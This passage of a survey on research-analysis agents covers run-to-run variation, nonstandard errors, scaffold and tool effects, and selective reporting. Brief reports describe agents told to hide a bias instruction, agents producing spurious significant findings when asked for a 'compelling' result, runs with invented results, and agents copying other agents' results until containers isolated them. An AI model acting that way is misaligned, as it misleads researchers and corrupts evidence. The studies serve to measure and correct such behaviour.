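Completed runs can give different estimates for three reasons. A run may contain an error, such as the zero event weights in the Higgs pipeline. The instructions may leave out a detail, such as what to do with records that have no date. Or the analysis may require a choice on which experts disagree, such as which sample to use to estimate the background. The table gives a test and a remedy for each cause.

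| Cause | How to recognize it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The code breaks a written instruction or a rule of statistics | Correct it and discard the result |
| Gap in the instructions | The person who set the task knows the answer when asked | Write the answer into the instructions |
| Defensible choice | Experts who know the purpose of the analysis still disagree | Run the alternatives and report them |

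When completed runs give different estimates, such as 1.2 in half the runs and 1.4 in the other half, someone has to compare the code to find out why.

### Clusters of estimates from data preparation

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, tested how much results vary on a task that a junior analyst might get. The data are 3,718 records of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick from 2013 to 2024. The models had to find out how often departments reappoint people, in five steps:

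1. Combine the 12 yearly files.
2. Mark a record as a reappointment if the same person has already appeared in the same position and organization.
3. Count the appointments and reappointments for each organization and year, and calculate the reappointment rate.
4. Fit a linear regression of that rate on the number of appointments.
5. Plot the data with the regression line.

Six models wrote the code: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2, Gemini Flash 3 and Gemini Pro 3. Each worked at four temperatures and received either one prompt for a single script or five prompts for five scripts. Each combination was run ten times, for a total of 480 runs. GPT-5-mini doesn't let users set the temperature, so its 80 runs cover only two distinct setups instead of eight. None of the models could run its code and revise it, so the experiment measures first drafts rather than full agents.

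Cui and Alexander scored every step on four measures:

- Completion: the code runs and produces the expected files.
- Concordance: the output is identical, after rounding, to that of a human analyst.
- Validity: the output has the right columns, data types and ranges of values.
- Consistency: the share of a setup's outputs that match its most common output.

Concordance covers only runs that produced output. Some GPT-5-mini setups completed the last step in 60 percent of runs, so even with perfect concordance they would produce a usable result only 60 percent of the time. For that step, concordance means only that an image file exists.

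Most models completed more runs with one prompt than with five, because an error in one script stopped all the later ones. With five prompts, Gemini Flash 3 got the file paths wrong at step 2 in every run. Temperature had no consistent effect on completion, and outputs differed between runs even at temperature zero.

Validity was high almost everywhere, while concordance was lowest at steps 2 and 3. The models usually produced a well-formed table, but often with different numbers. The regression slopes fell into distinct clusters, some positive and some negative. Cui and Alexander attribute the clusters to data preparation. Some scripts left out files or read the years differently, and others differed in how they broke sorting ties or handled missing organizations.

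A small omission in the prompt can noticeably change the results. The prompt didn't specify how to handle the 56 records, about 1.5 percent of the total, that have no organization. The regression has roughly 200 rows, one for each organization and year. A script that treats "missing" as an organization adds up to 12 rows with about five appointments each, while a script that drops these records adds none. The prompt also didn't specify how to handle records that the government had marked as reappointments but that appear in the data for the first time. Clearing those marks lowers the rate, because someone first appointed before 2013 is then counted as new. This might explain why nearly all the rates that differed from the human analyst's were too low.

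The conclusion changed less than the slope did. In most runs, the agent found no significant relationship, as the human analyst had. With five prompts, no run had a *t*-statistic above 2 in absolute value (the usual threshold for significance), and with one prompt, only a few did.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, try to reproduce 72 coefficients from a 2014 paper on immigration and support for social policy. Both agents matched every coefficient when they had the original code. Without it, Claude Code matched fewer than 1 percent exactly and Codex at most 39 percent, even with a description of the statistical model. The agents matched the sign and significance much more often, for 69 and 78 percent of the coefficients when they had only the methods and for over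 91 percent when they also had the model description.

Alizadeh and colleagues trace most of the remaining differences to four choices that appear in neither the original paper nor its supplement. In one survey, for example, the code 999,996 in the income column means that the person didn't answer. An agent has to decide whether to drop those people or fill in a value, and if it overlooks the code, it treats them as having incomes of nearly one million. Together, the four choices changed the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents. The original analysis code specified all four, so this variation reflects a gap in the documentation rather than a scientific disagreement.

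### When one choice accounts for most of the spread

Better documentation doesn't help when the question has several reasonable meanings. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 Claude Code agents (100 using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 using Opus 4.6) test six hypotheses about trading in a large US stock fund between 2015 and 2024. For each hypothesis, an agent estimated how much some feature of the market had changed per year. The design follows a study of human finance researchers that took about 27 person-years. The agent version took about 25 hours and cost $1,558.

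The agents worked in isolated containers because some had found and copied other agents' results in trial runs. The table gives the interquartile range of the estimates (the width of the middle half) and the single choice that explained most of their variance.

| Feature | Interquartile range, percentage points per year | Most influential choice | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
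| Quoted spread | 0.43 | Logarithms or original values | 88% |
| Realized spread | 5.28 | How to weight the trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility | 0.54 | Logarithms or original values | 21% |
| Price impact | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% |

One choice therefore explains most of the variance for three of the six features. The low figure for volatility is somewhat misleading, because the choice about logarithms accounts for most of the spread among typical agents. The interquartile range was at most 0.12 among agents that made the same choice, compared with 0.54 overall. A few extreme estimates probably account for much of the remaining variance.

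Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it grew by 6.1 percent a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6 percent. Both results can be right, because the fund's share price rose strongly over the decade. The hypothesis didn't specify whether "volume" meant dollars or shares.

The Sonnet and Opus agents also tended to choose different methods. To measure market efficiency, 87 percent of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation (how well one price change predicts the next), while all the Opus agents used variance ratios, which compare price movements over short and long periods. Gao and Xiao then repeated the first stage with 35 Codex agents. The question was as ambiguous as before, but 34 of these agents measured volume in shares, and the interquartile range for volume fell from 10.7 to 1.7 points.

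### Whether agents vary more or less than people

Gao and Xiao conclude that agents explore a narrower range of methods than people do. All 150 agents fitted a linear trend over time. No agent calculated relative changes, although 58 percent of the human teams in the earlier study did. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their instructions, which asked for an average change per year, may have encouraged the linear trend.

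Alizadeh and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a second experiment, in which each of their two agents made 20 attempts to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. They compared the results with those from 20 of the 73 human teams that had tested the same hypothesis on the same data. In their view, Codex matched the methodological diversity of the human teams and Claude Code exceeded it.

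| | Claude Code | Codex | Human teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical models estimated in total | 1,058 | 359 | 342 |
| Typical similarity between two models in the group | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Runs or teams that used the original paper's 13 countries | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Estimates whose 95% interval includes zero | 77% | 61% | 59% |

The similarity score for two models is the share of their combined choices that appear in both. By this measure, Claude Code was as diverse as the human teams, and Codex was clearly less diverse. Claude Code's advantage is in the number of models, which an agent can increase by making small changes to one approach. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, but both agents rarely did. However, Claude Code often planned checks that no human team had planned, such as repeating the analysis with one country left out.

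The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Agents can easily produce more variants than people, but those variants may all start from the same few approaches. Variation also depends on how much freedom the task allows. Gao and Xiao asked for one estimate per hypothesis, while the immigration task allowed each run to report any number. Neither study supports a general claim that agents vary more or less than people.

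A few choices do not always explain the variation, either. Balaji and colleagues report that in the original immigration study, the choices the organizers identified explained only 2.6 percent of the variance in the human teams' results, and 95.2 percent remained unexplained.

### Nonstandard errors and standard errors

A standard error covers the chance involved in drawing the sample, but not the choice of analysis. Menkveld and colleagues, who ran the human finance study, introduced the term "nonstandard error" for the spread among analysts who use the same data. For repeated runs of an agent, a simple version is the standard deviation of their estimates,

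s = √( Σᵢ (β̂ᵢ − β̄)² / (n − 1) ),

where *β̂ᵢ* is the estimate from run *i* and *β̄* is the average over *n* runs. Suppose an effect has a sampling standard error of 0.08 and a between-run spread of 0.05. If the two are independent, their variances add up, and the total error of a single run is

√(0.08² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.09.

In the market study, the interquartile range across agents was between 0.6 and 15 times the typical agent's standard error, and more than 3 times for four of the six features. In a normal distribution, the interquartile range is about 1.35 standard deviations, so a ratio of 3 means the standard deviation across agents is about 2.2 times the standard error. For those four features, a reader who saw only the standard error from one run would seriously underestimate how much another run could differ.

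However, repeating an analysis doesn't provide new data. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) points out that repeated runs on one market history measure how much the agents vary on that history, not whether a result would hold under other market conditions. If an agent writes the same script every time, its between-run spread is zero, but repeating the run doesn't reduce the standard error of its estimate.

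Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, derive the addition of variances from the law of total variance. If *D* is the sample and *M* the method of analysis, then

Var(β̂) = E_M[ Var_D(β̂ | M) ] + Var_M( E_D[β̂ | M] ).

The first term is the average sampling variance for a fixed method. The second is the variance between methods after averaging each method's estimates over many possible samples. But researchers usually have only one sample, and the spread they observe also includes differences in how the methods react to chance features of that sample. This part already contributes to each method's standard error, so adding the observed spread to the first term counts it twice.

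In an extreme case, each run analyzes a random half of the data and gets an estimate with a standard error of 0.08. The runs on one dataset will have a spread of about 0.057 just because they use different halves. Adding the two as variances gives a combined standard error of 0.098, but the standard error of any single run is still 0.08. This sum works best when the methods would give different answers even with unlimited data.

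The sum makes sense only if several other conditions hold. All the runs must estimate the same quantity, which rules out combining dollar volume and share volume. Someone must first remove the runs with errors. The agent must not choose its method according to the result, because that shifts the estimates in one direction, and a wider interval doesn't correct this bias. The mix of methods must also represent a reasonable range of analyses, not just those that one model tends to produce.

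Averaging many runs doesn't resolve a disagreement over methods either. More runs only measure the disagreement more precisely. With ten runs, the formula gives an error of √(0.08² + 0.05²/10), or 0.082, for predicting the average of an unlimited number of runs. But if the runs differ because experts disagree about the right method, there is no particular reason to think the average is correct.

Miao and colleagues found that estimates from the immigration data varied widely. After removing analyses with serious errors, they had 4,392 from agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the middle 95 percent of the estimates spanned an interval 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's confidence interval. This is partly because they gave some agents strong opinions for or against immigration and pooled different survey questions and measures of immigration. Analyses that used the number of immigrants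 in a country tended to give negative effects, while those that used new arrivals tended to give positive ones.

Miao and colleagues measure how unusual a reported result is among the alternative analyses, instead of adding the spread to the standard error. Their *m*-value is twice the share of analyses with a result at least as far out in the same direction, so if 2 percent of the analyses are at least as extreme, the *m*-value is 0.04. They examined 897 analyses by human teams and found that 13.5 percent had an *m*-value below 0.05. If the teams had picked their analyses at random from the same distribution, the expected share would be 5 percent.

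### Steering and selective reporting

When an analysis costs a few dollars, a researcher can easily run it many times and publish only the preferred result. In the immigration experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs with a neutral prompt. If each new run has a 10 percent chance of finding support, at least one of 20 will do so 88 percent of the time. This is the pass@k calculation, with "success" defined as reaching the conclusion the researcher wanted. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, the 20 runs would cost about $34.

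A researcher can also steer the agent with the prompt. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses with two Claude models and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The agents tested one hypothesis for each of three datasets: the soccer data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a US election survey. Bertran and colleagues specified which quantity to estimate so that agents could not disagree because they had measured different things. They also assigned each agent one of five personas. Agents with the neutral persona were told only to be rigorous, those with the second doubted the hypothesis, and those with the third believed it. Agents with the other two were told to search for supporting results, and under the more extreme of these personas they also had to hide that instruction from the reader.

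Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the language models tested, checked the full record of each run for invented results, estimates of the wrong quantity and other serious faults. It passed 3,303 runs, or 67 percent. On the election survey, estimates ranged from negative to positive even among the runs that passed. Sonnet 4.5 may have been lenient toward related models, as Collider-Bench's judge may have been. It excluded 18 percent of its own runs and 26 to 48 percent of each of the other models' runs.

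On the election survey, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher for the most extreme persona than for the skeptical one. On the programming trial, it was 66 points higher. These differences partly reflect obedience to instructions, because the extreme persona's prompt required the strongest possible evidence for the hypothesis. The difference between the believing and doubting personas was modest. The audit excluded 57 percent of the extreme persona's runs and 23 percent of the neutral persona's, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

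The evidence on beliefs alone is mixed. Miao and colleagues told agents only what to believe about immigration, which produced 72 percent of the gap in estimates between human teams with opposing views. Alizadeh and colleagues found no clear shift in estimates after giving agents an anti-immigration belief. The findings may differ because of how many analyses the agents searched through. Miao's agents tried 100 analyses over ten rounds and then chose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs had nearly the same average result in the first round, but their results diverged over the next nine and diverged further when they chose which analysis to report. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run, which leaves out the effect of that choice.

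A prompt can also change an agent's conclusions while leaving its estimates almost the same. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked for the results that best fit the hypothesis, the number of Claude Code runs that concluded in favor of it rose from 2 out of 20 to 18, but the distribution of estimates barely changed. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5. Twelve of Claude Code's 20 plans didn't state what would count as support, and at least 10 of those 12 runs then claimed it. Comparing only the estimates would have missed this, so the instructions also need to include the rule for drawing a conclusion.

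Newer models have the same weakness. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated trials of an employment program that had no effect, then asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding". A single test chosen in advance would be significant 5 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54 percent of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88 percent, and the highest rate among the four agents was 98 percent. The data contain nine outcomes at two points in time. If these 18 outcomes were independent, testing each once and reporting the best would give a significant result 60 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁸). Rates above that require a wider search, such as through subgroups of participants.

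Gunsilius and colleagues correct for this by replaying the agent. They take the analysis it chose, with *p*-value *u*, and run that analysis on many smaller samples of the data. They divide these samples into favorable ones, where the *p*-value is at most *u*, and unfavorable ones. Then they restart the agent on samples from both groups and count how often it chooses the same analysis again. If it does so with frequency *a₁* on favorable samples and *a₀* on unfavorable ones, the corrected *p*-value is

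u·a₁ / [ u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀ ].

For example, an agent might report *p* = 0.03 and choose the same analysis on 60 percent of the favorable samples but only 25 percent of the unfavorable ones. The corrected value is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.2425), or about 0.07, which is no longer significant at the 5 percent level. If the agent chose the analysis equally often in both groups, the *p*-value would stay at 0.03. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5 percent. The correction assumes that the researcher fixed the prompt before seeing any results, so it doesn't account for someone running the agent 20 times and keeping the best run.

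### Why agreement between runs doesn't prove them right

Runs of one model can agree because they share a mistake, as when seven of nine clinical analyses left out the same 184 eyes. Mehta tested an agent that answered factual questions only when three runs agreed. Its answers were correct 87 to 88 percent of the time, about 6 to 14 points more than with a single run. Agreement therefore helps, but less than it would if the errors were independent. Suppose each run is right 80 percent of the time and all wrong runs give the same wrong answer. Three independent runs would then all be right in 51.2 percent of cases and all wrong in 0.8 percent, so an answer they agreed on would be right more than 98 percent of the time.

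Discussion between agents may also produce agreement without improving the analysis. After Gao and Xiao's market agents received written reviews from other agents, 42 percent changed how they measured something, but the spread of their results barely changed. When the agents then saw the five top-rated reports, the spread within some groups of measures fell by 80 to 99 percent, which Gao and Xiao attribute mostly to imitation. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87 percent switched to shares, while 68 percent of those that had used shares switched to dollars, with no analytical reason for either change.

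Disagreement is also hard to interpret. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) used seven sets of scores from language models to measure 13 features of companies' earnings calls. The calls on which the scores differed most did not lead to more disagreement among financial analysts or to more volatile share prices. Disagreement between models may therefore reflect differences in the models' tendencies more than ambiguity in the text. Cui and Alexander recommend running models from at least two providers, which can still reveal a tendency that all runs of one model share.

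### Removing the spread or reporting it

Researchers disagree about whether variation between runs is a defect to remove with better instructions or uncertainty to report. The case for better instructions rests on evidence that gaps in the instructions cause much of the variation. In a reproduction test by Alizadeh and colleagues, supplying the original code removed all of the variation. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human team from the soccer study, and the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result even though they were free to depart from the method.

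Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science*, turn this idea into an automatic test. One model writes a description of its analysis and the code for it. A second model sees only the description and must write new code that gives the same result. If it can't, the description lacks something. On 1,032 questions, the models with more reproducible descriptions also tended to be more accurate. However, a complete description of a wrong analysis would still pass. The study also covers only models from 2024 and early 2025.

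Better instructions also require someone to foresee the gaps, which is difficult. Bertran and colleagues used a prepared list of choices to classify the agents' work, but about a third of the 1,120 items they recovered were not on it. A complete plan would also remove some of the flexibility that makes agents useful for exploring data. Gunsilius and colleagues accept that writing a complete plan in advance would prevent the selection they study, but point out that most people don't use agents that way.

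Even a perfect plan can hide uncertainty. If Gao and Xiao had told every agent to measure volume in shares, the spread in results would have almost vanished. Readers would have learned that volume fell, but not that the answer depends on the unit. Writing a plan in advance keeps researchers from choosing the unit that gives the result they prefer, but the planned unit may still not be the right one.

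The case for reporting the spread depends on the different analyses all being defensible. Miao and colleagues had reviewers check 160 final analyses, many with opposing conclusions. An AI reviewer passed 86 percent. In a sample of 40, 78 percent passed with at least two of three human reviewers, but the reviewers often disagreed. They also judged structured summaries instead of the code, so they could easily have missed mistakes like zero weights.

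Reporting the spread as a single interval also assumes that results reached by more runs deserve more weight. But if 34 of 35 agents count shares out of a shared habit, their agreement is little evidence that shares are the better unit. Listing the results under each defensible choice avoids this problem, because the list doesn't depend on how often a model makes that choice. It makes sense to remove errors first, then fill the gaps that the person who set the task can fill, and list results this way for the choices that remain.

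ForkSCOPE, the system by Balaji and colleagues, finds the choices for such a list by using language models to extract them from the code and reports of many runs. It merges different descriptions of the same action, groups the alternatives that exclude one another, and links each one to the lines of code behind it. It can also find silent decisions, which appear in the code but not in the written report. The system hides how each alternative would change the result while reviewers judge whether the alternatives are sound. Other programs, such as Boba, can then run all the combinations of alternatives.

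Gao and Xiao list the choices before running anything. One agent proposes alternatives, and another rejects the invalid ones and selects the significance test before any estimates exist. A script then runs the remaining combinations. Gao and Xiao applied this method to ten published papers at a median cost of $56 per paper. The share of analyses that kept both the sign and the significance of the published result ranged from zero to 78 percent, depending on the paper and the outcome.

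These maps can also change from run to run. When Gao and Xiao repeated the whole procedure with a model from another company, the second model reached the same overall verdict as the first on only six of the ten papers. For one paper, the share of supporting analyses rose from 10 to 46 percent because the second model never proposed an important control for trends over time. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) maps the alternatives for a much larger set of papers, including 306 with directional claims, but uses only one run per paper and acknowledges that it is unknown how much the choices, ratings and results would change if different agents repeated the work.

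## How much of the reliability comes from the software around the model

An agent's success rate measures its model and scaffold together. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of the software problems in SWE-bench Pro with one scaffold and 55.4 percent with Anthropic's Claude Code. The six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another with the first scaffold, so switching scaffolds made a bigger difference than switching between those models.

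To find out how much the scaffold contributes, researchers hold the model fixed and change the software around it. In a scientific pipeline, a natural choice is to vary the tools, so that in one variant the agent can call programs that experts have written and tested, and in the other it has to write that code itself.

### HEPTAPOD with and without its tools

Menzo and colleagues published such an experiment in July 2026, using their scaffold HEPTAPOD and gpt-oss-120b, an open model OpenAI released in 2025. The agent worked through the leptoquark simulation, in which it had to recover three masses. Every run began with the same prompt, particle description and settings files for the simulation programs.

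In one variant, the agent had HEPTAPOD's domain tools, which run the simulation programs, group particles into jets and reconstruct masses. Each tool specifies the type of each input, and the scaffold rejects a call with the wrong types before anything runs. In the other variant, the agent had only general tools for files, shell commands and Python. To keep the comparison fair, Menzo and colleagues told this agent where the programs were and gave it short, working examples of how to start them.

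Each run was scored on the physics files it produced, in any of several formats, regardless of how the agent had made them. A run succeeded if it recovered all three masses and included a plot. The agent succeeded in 7 of 10 runs with the domain tools and in none of 10 without them.

| Last stage passed | Runs with domain tools | Runs without them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 |
| Model files | 0 | 1 |
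| Mass reconstruction, but with wrong masses or no plot | 3 | 4 |
| Correct masses | 7 | 0 |

Many of the runs without domain tools failed because of malformed tool calls. The model has to write each call's arguments in JSON, a text format with strict rules for quotation marks and line breaks. Without the domain tools, it often had to fit an entire script into one argument, and it made at least one formatting error in 9 of the 10 runs. The scaffold returned the error message and allowed up to two corrections, but about half of these failures still ended the run. With the domain tools, the arguments were short, such as a file name and a number of events. Only two runs had a malformed call, and the model corrected it both times.

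The agent without domain tools also reconstructed the mass incorrectly. Each event contains two leptons and two jets, so there are two ways to pair each lepton with a jet. The intended method chooses the pairing whose two masses are closest to each other and records the smaller mass. In the runs that reached this step, the agent's own code produced distributions that were empty or collapsed to zero. One of these runs had no malformed calls, so correct JSON alone would not have been enough.

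The domain tools also gave the agent information that the other variant lacked, because the reconstruction tool has the definition of the mass built in and the prompt did not define it precisely. The missing definition doesn't explain an empty distribution, but it could have made success harder even with working code. A third variant, with general tools and a written definition, would show how much the definition mattered.

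Ten runs per variant are enough to detect a gap this large. If the tools made no difference, the seven successes would be spread at random over the 20 runs. There are 77,520 ways to choose 7 runs out of 20, and in 240 of them all seven belong to the same variant, so the probability of a split this extreme is about 0.003 (Fisher's exact test). A result of 7 successes against 4 would have given a *p*-value of 0.37, which is no evidence of a difference. The size of the effect is still uncertain, because the 95 percent interval for the difference, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from 29 to 89 percentage points.

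### ESFlow and the effect of repairs

Zhou, Qian and Leung tested a stricter design in *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (2026). In their framework, ESFlow, the language model writes a list of steps instead of analysis code. It reads a catalog of 24 tools for studying rivers and land water in a climate model, then names the tools to use and connects their inputs and outputs. A separate program checks the list against the catalog and runs it. The tools contain about 5,000 lines of Python, while a typical list has 15 lines.

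The benchmark has seven tasks, from a 3-step summary of river flow to a 23-step comparison of the water cycle in six river basins. Six models attempted each task four times with ESFlow and four times by writing a free-form Python script, for 168 runs per method. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Microsoft's small open model Phi-4. Zhou and colleagues then returned the error message to the model in every run that had crashed and allowed up to three rounds of repair.

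| Outcome | ESFlow, one attempt | ESFlow, after repairs | Free code, one attempt | Free code, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the reference exactly | 137 | 143 | 9 | 15 |
| Silent failure | 8 | 8 | 27 | 66 |
| Obviously wrong output | 0 | 3 | 21 | 37 |
| Crash or missing output | 23 | 14 | 111 | 50 |

With ESFlow, repairs got nine crashed runs to finish, and six of those matched the reference. With free code, repairs got 61 runs to finish, but only six matched, and 39 became silent failures. A user who discarded every crash and every obviously wrong output would have been left with 81 plausible results from free code, 66 of them wrong, and 151 from ESFlow, 8 of them wrong.

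In free code, a model may fix a wrong file path and then make a mistake with units or grid-cell weighting that doesn't cause a crash. ESFlow's tools handle units and weighting. The three strongest models (Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) accounted for 26 of the 39 crashes that turned into silent failures. With ESFlow, the same three models succeeded in 83 of 84 single attempts, and a repair fixed the remaining one.

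However, the scoring favors ESFlow. Success requires output that matches the reference bit for bit, and the reference is a workflow that the researchers composed by hand. A model using ESFlow gets identical numbers if it picks the right tools and settings, while a correct script that adds numbers in a different order may not. In one silent failure, GPT-5's script mistakenly left out a correction for cells that are partly ocean, but its basin averages were within 1 to 2 percent of the reference, which would pass the tolerances that many evaluators use. Still, scoring can't account for most of the gap, since 111 of the 168 free scripts crashed or left out a required file.

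### The argument for constraining agents

The argument for giving agents fixed tools has three premises: most failures happen in execution, validated tools remove those failures, and the tools cover the task. The premises have to hold together. Let *F* be the failure rate without tools, *c* the share of failures that occur on tasks the tools cover, *e* the share of those that come only from execution, *r* the share of execution failures that the tools remove, and *n* the rate of new failures that the tools cause. The failure rate with tools is then

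F′ = F(1 − c·e·r) + n.

Suppose that *F* is 90 percent, *e* and *r* are both 0.9, and the tools cause no new failures. The failure rate then falls to 17 percent if the tools cover every task, but only to 54 percent if they cover tasks that account for half of the failures.

**Most failures are in execution.** Singh and Vempati (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *HEPToolBench 1.2*. They gave 42 model setups the same five requests for particle-physics software in two forms. In the first, the model had to write the commands in the software's own syntax. In the second, it filled in named fields, such as the beam energy, and ordinary code turned these into commands. The models answered 21 of 210 requests correctly in the first form and 159 in the second. They gave a single response to each request and could not run anything, so the results show how models write commands rather than how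 whole agents perform.

The scoring exaggerates the gap because it rejected commands inside formatting marks but removed the same marks from the fields. In a subset of 85 answers per form, the totals under a common rule were 11 and 72, still a large difference.

Singh and Vempati also classified 306 failed outputs written in the software's own syntax, and 302 of them contained a syntax or format error. Many of these also had missing or wrong physics, so correcting the syntax would not have fixed them. Excluding those leaves 119 to 265 failures (39 to 87 percent) caused by syntax or format alone, depending on whether a missing value counts as a physics error. The premise is therefore plausible for this kind of work, but less certain than 302 out of 306 suggests. DrSai's results also support the premise, because its success rate at code generation fell to zero without its domain language.

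Validated tools remove mistakes in units, weighting and algorithms. Zhou and colleagues found none in the single-attempt runs with ESFlow. But a model can still give a correct tool the wrong settings. On the 13-step water-balance task, o4-mini entered the period 1985–1989 as a list of two years in all four runs, and the tool accepted the list and analyzed two years instead of five. Haiku 4.5 and Phi-4 also crashed in every single-attempt run of the two longest tasks.

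Tools can even make a weak model worse. *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026) tested agents that answer questions about digital models of buildings. Hand-written tools lowered the accuracy of GLM 4.5 Air from 25.7 to 15.4 percent, because the model kept calling them without making progress until it ran out of steps. The newer GLM 4.7 did about equally well with and without them. Extra scaffolding also hurt in physics, where DrSai did better without document retrieval.

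Benchmarks can easily overstate how well the tools cover the task, because researchers tend to choose tasks that their tools support. In a later experiment with the HEPTABench framework, Menzo and colleagues left two of ten decay calculations out of the comparison because the domain tools could not handle them. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring what the tools do where they apply, but a physicist with all ten problems would see a smaller benefit. Zhou and colleagues warn that some models will build a workflow from the available tools even when the request is outside the tool catalog's scope.

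The main objection to fixed tools in research is that nobody can write and validate a tool for an analysis that nobody has thought of. The agents of Moreno's group chose their own event selections and statistical methods, so they could attempt a measurement without a ready-made procedure. HEPTAPOD therefore combines fixed tools with free code. Menzo and colleagues recommend a tool for operations that recur in many analyses, have stable inputs and outputs, or call external programs, and free code for one-off work such as an unusual plot. They point out that experts can validate a tool once, whereas free code has to be checked again in every run.

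### Whether stronger models still benefit

The HEPTAPOD result comes from an older open model, and Menzo and colleagues expect that stronger models may gain less. Their HEPTABench experiments from October 2026 support this for short calculations but not for a long one.

The short tasks were eight calculations of how quickly a particle decays, each repeated ten times. Domain tools raised Claude Haiku 4.5's completely correct runs from 6 to 63 out of 80. GPT-5.5 got all 80 right with general tools alone, so domain tools could not have improved its score, though they could have made its runs cheaper or its work easier to check.

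The long task was to calculate which long-lived particles a detector far from the collision point could find, which requires combining decay rates, simulated collisions, particle paths and the detector's geometry. Four systems each attempted it five times with domain tools and five times without: Claude Code with Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6. Only 3 of the 20 runs without domain tools reached the pass mark of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, but all 20 runs with them did. With the tools, every system's average score rose and its scores varied less between runs. How much the tools help therefore depends on how hard the task is for the model, and newer models may need them only for longer analyses.

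Results from software engineering differ on how much the scaffold matters. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 53.6 percent on coding tasks depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2 and 77.6 percent. This suggests that scaffolds matter less for stronger models, but the Opus range covers only three scaffolds and combines two models.

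Zhang and colleagues argue that, on long tasks, the scaffold often matters at least as much as the choice among leading models. They divide the variance in scores into parts due to the model, the scaffold, and the interaction between them, which is large when a scaffold helps some models more than others. The size of each part depends heavily on which models and scaffolds are compared.

| | Without tools | With tools |
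|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 90% | 95% |
| Another strong model | 85% | 95% |
| Weak model | 10% | 80% |

In a comparison of the first strong model with the weak one, the model accounts for 48 percent of the variance, the tools for 30 percent and the interaction for 22 percent. In a comparison of the two strong models, the tools' share rises to 82 percent. Yet the tools raise the average score by 37.5 percentage points in the first comparison and only 7.5 in the second. The gain in score is therefore more useful than the share of variance to someone choosing a scaffold.

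*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that the scaffold had almost no effect on whether a run succeeded. The scaffold explained 0.3 percent of the variance in success, compared with 2.7 percent for the model and 32 percent for the task. It had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another. The type of scaffold tested helps explain the small effect on success, because all were general coding scaffolds and none supplied the solution to a difficult part of the work in the way that HEPTAPOD's reconstruction tool does.

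A scaffold's benefit may not carry over to another model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that whether a scaffold helped or hurt depended on the model. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), agreement between model rankings under different scaffolds ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the computational results of published studies. Rankings may therefore be more stable for scientific work than for browsing, though one benchmark isn't much evidence.

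### When every run makes the same mistake

Shared tools make runs more alike, whether the tools are right or wrong. If a tool converts units incorrectly, every run that uses it will contain the error, but an expert can fix the error for every user by correcting the tool once. While Zhou and colleagues were developing ESFlow, one catalog entry omitted a variable's name, and every model they tested guessed the wrong name. Correcting the entry solved the problem for all of them.

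A less obvious example comes from the long-lived-particle task, where one output is the weakest interaction strength at which the detector could find a particle of a given mass. For the lightest particle in the published results, the reference value is 8.62 millionths. With domain tools, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 gave 10.6 to 10.7 millionths in all ten runs, about 23 percent too high. All ten still passed, because this output counts for only part of the score. Opus 4.8 had a median of 8.62 with the same tools, so the tools could produce the reference value. Both OpenAI models probably made the same choice when using them, but Menzo and colleagues don't identify the cause.

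A benchmark can miss a faulty tool if the reference solution uses the same code. Menzo and colleagues acknowledge that their domain tools and reference calculations have a common origin, and ESFlow's reference workflows use ESFlow's own tools. High scores then show that agents can operate the tools, but the tools need a separate test. For one set of decay calculations, Menzo and colleagues compared the reference values with an independent numerical calculation, and the two agreed to better than one part in ten billion. Tools also need retesting when the software around them changes, since a climate model may rename a variable or change its output without causing an error.

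### Free exploration with a separate standard of evidence

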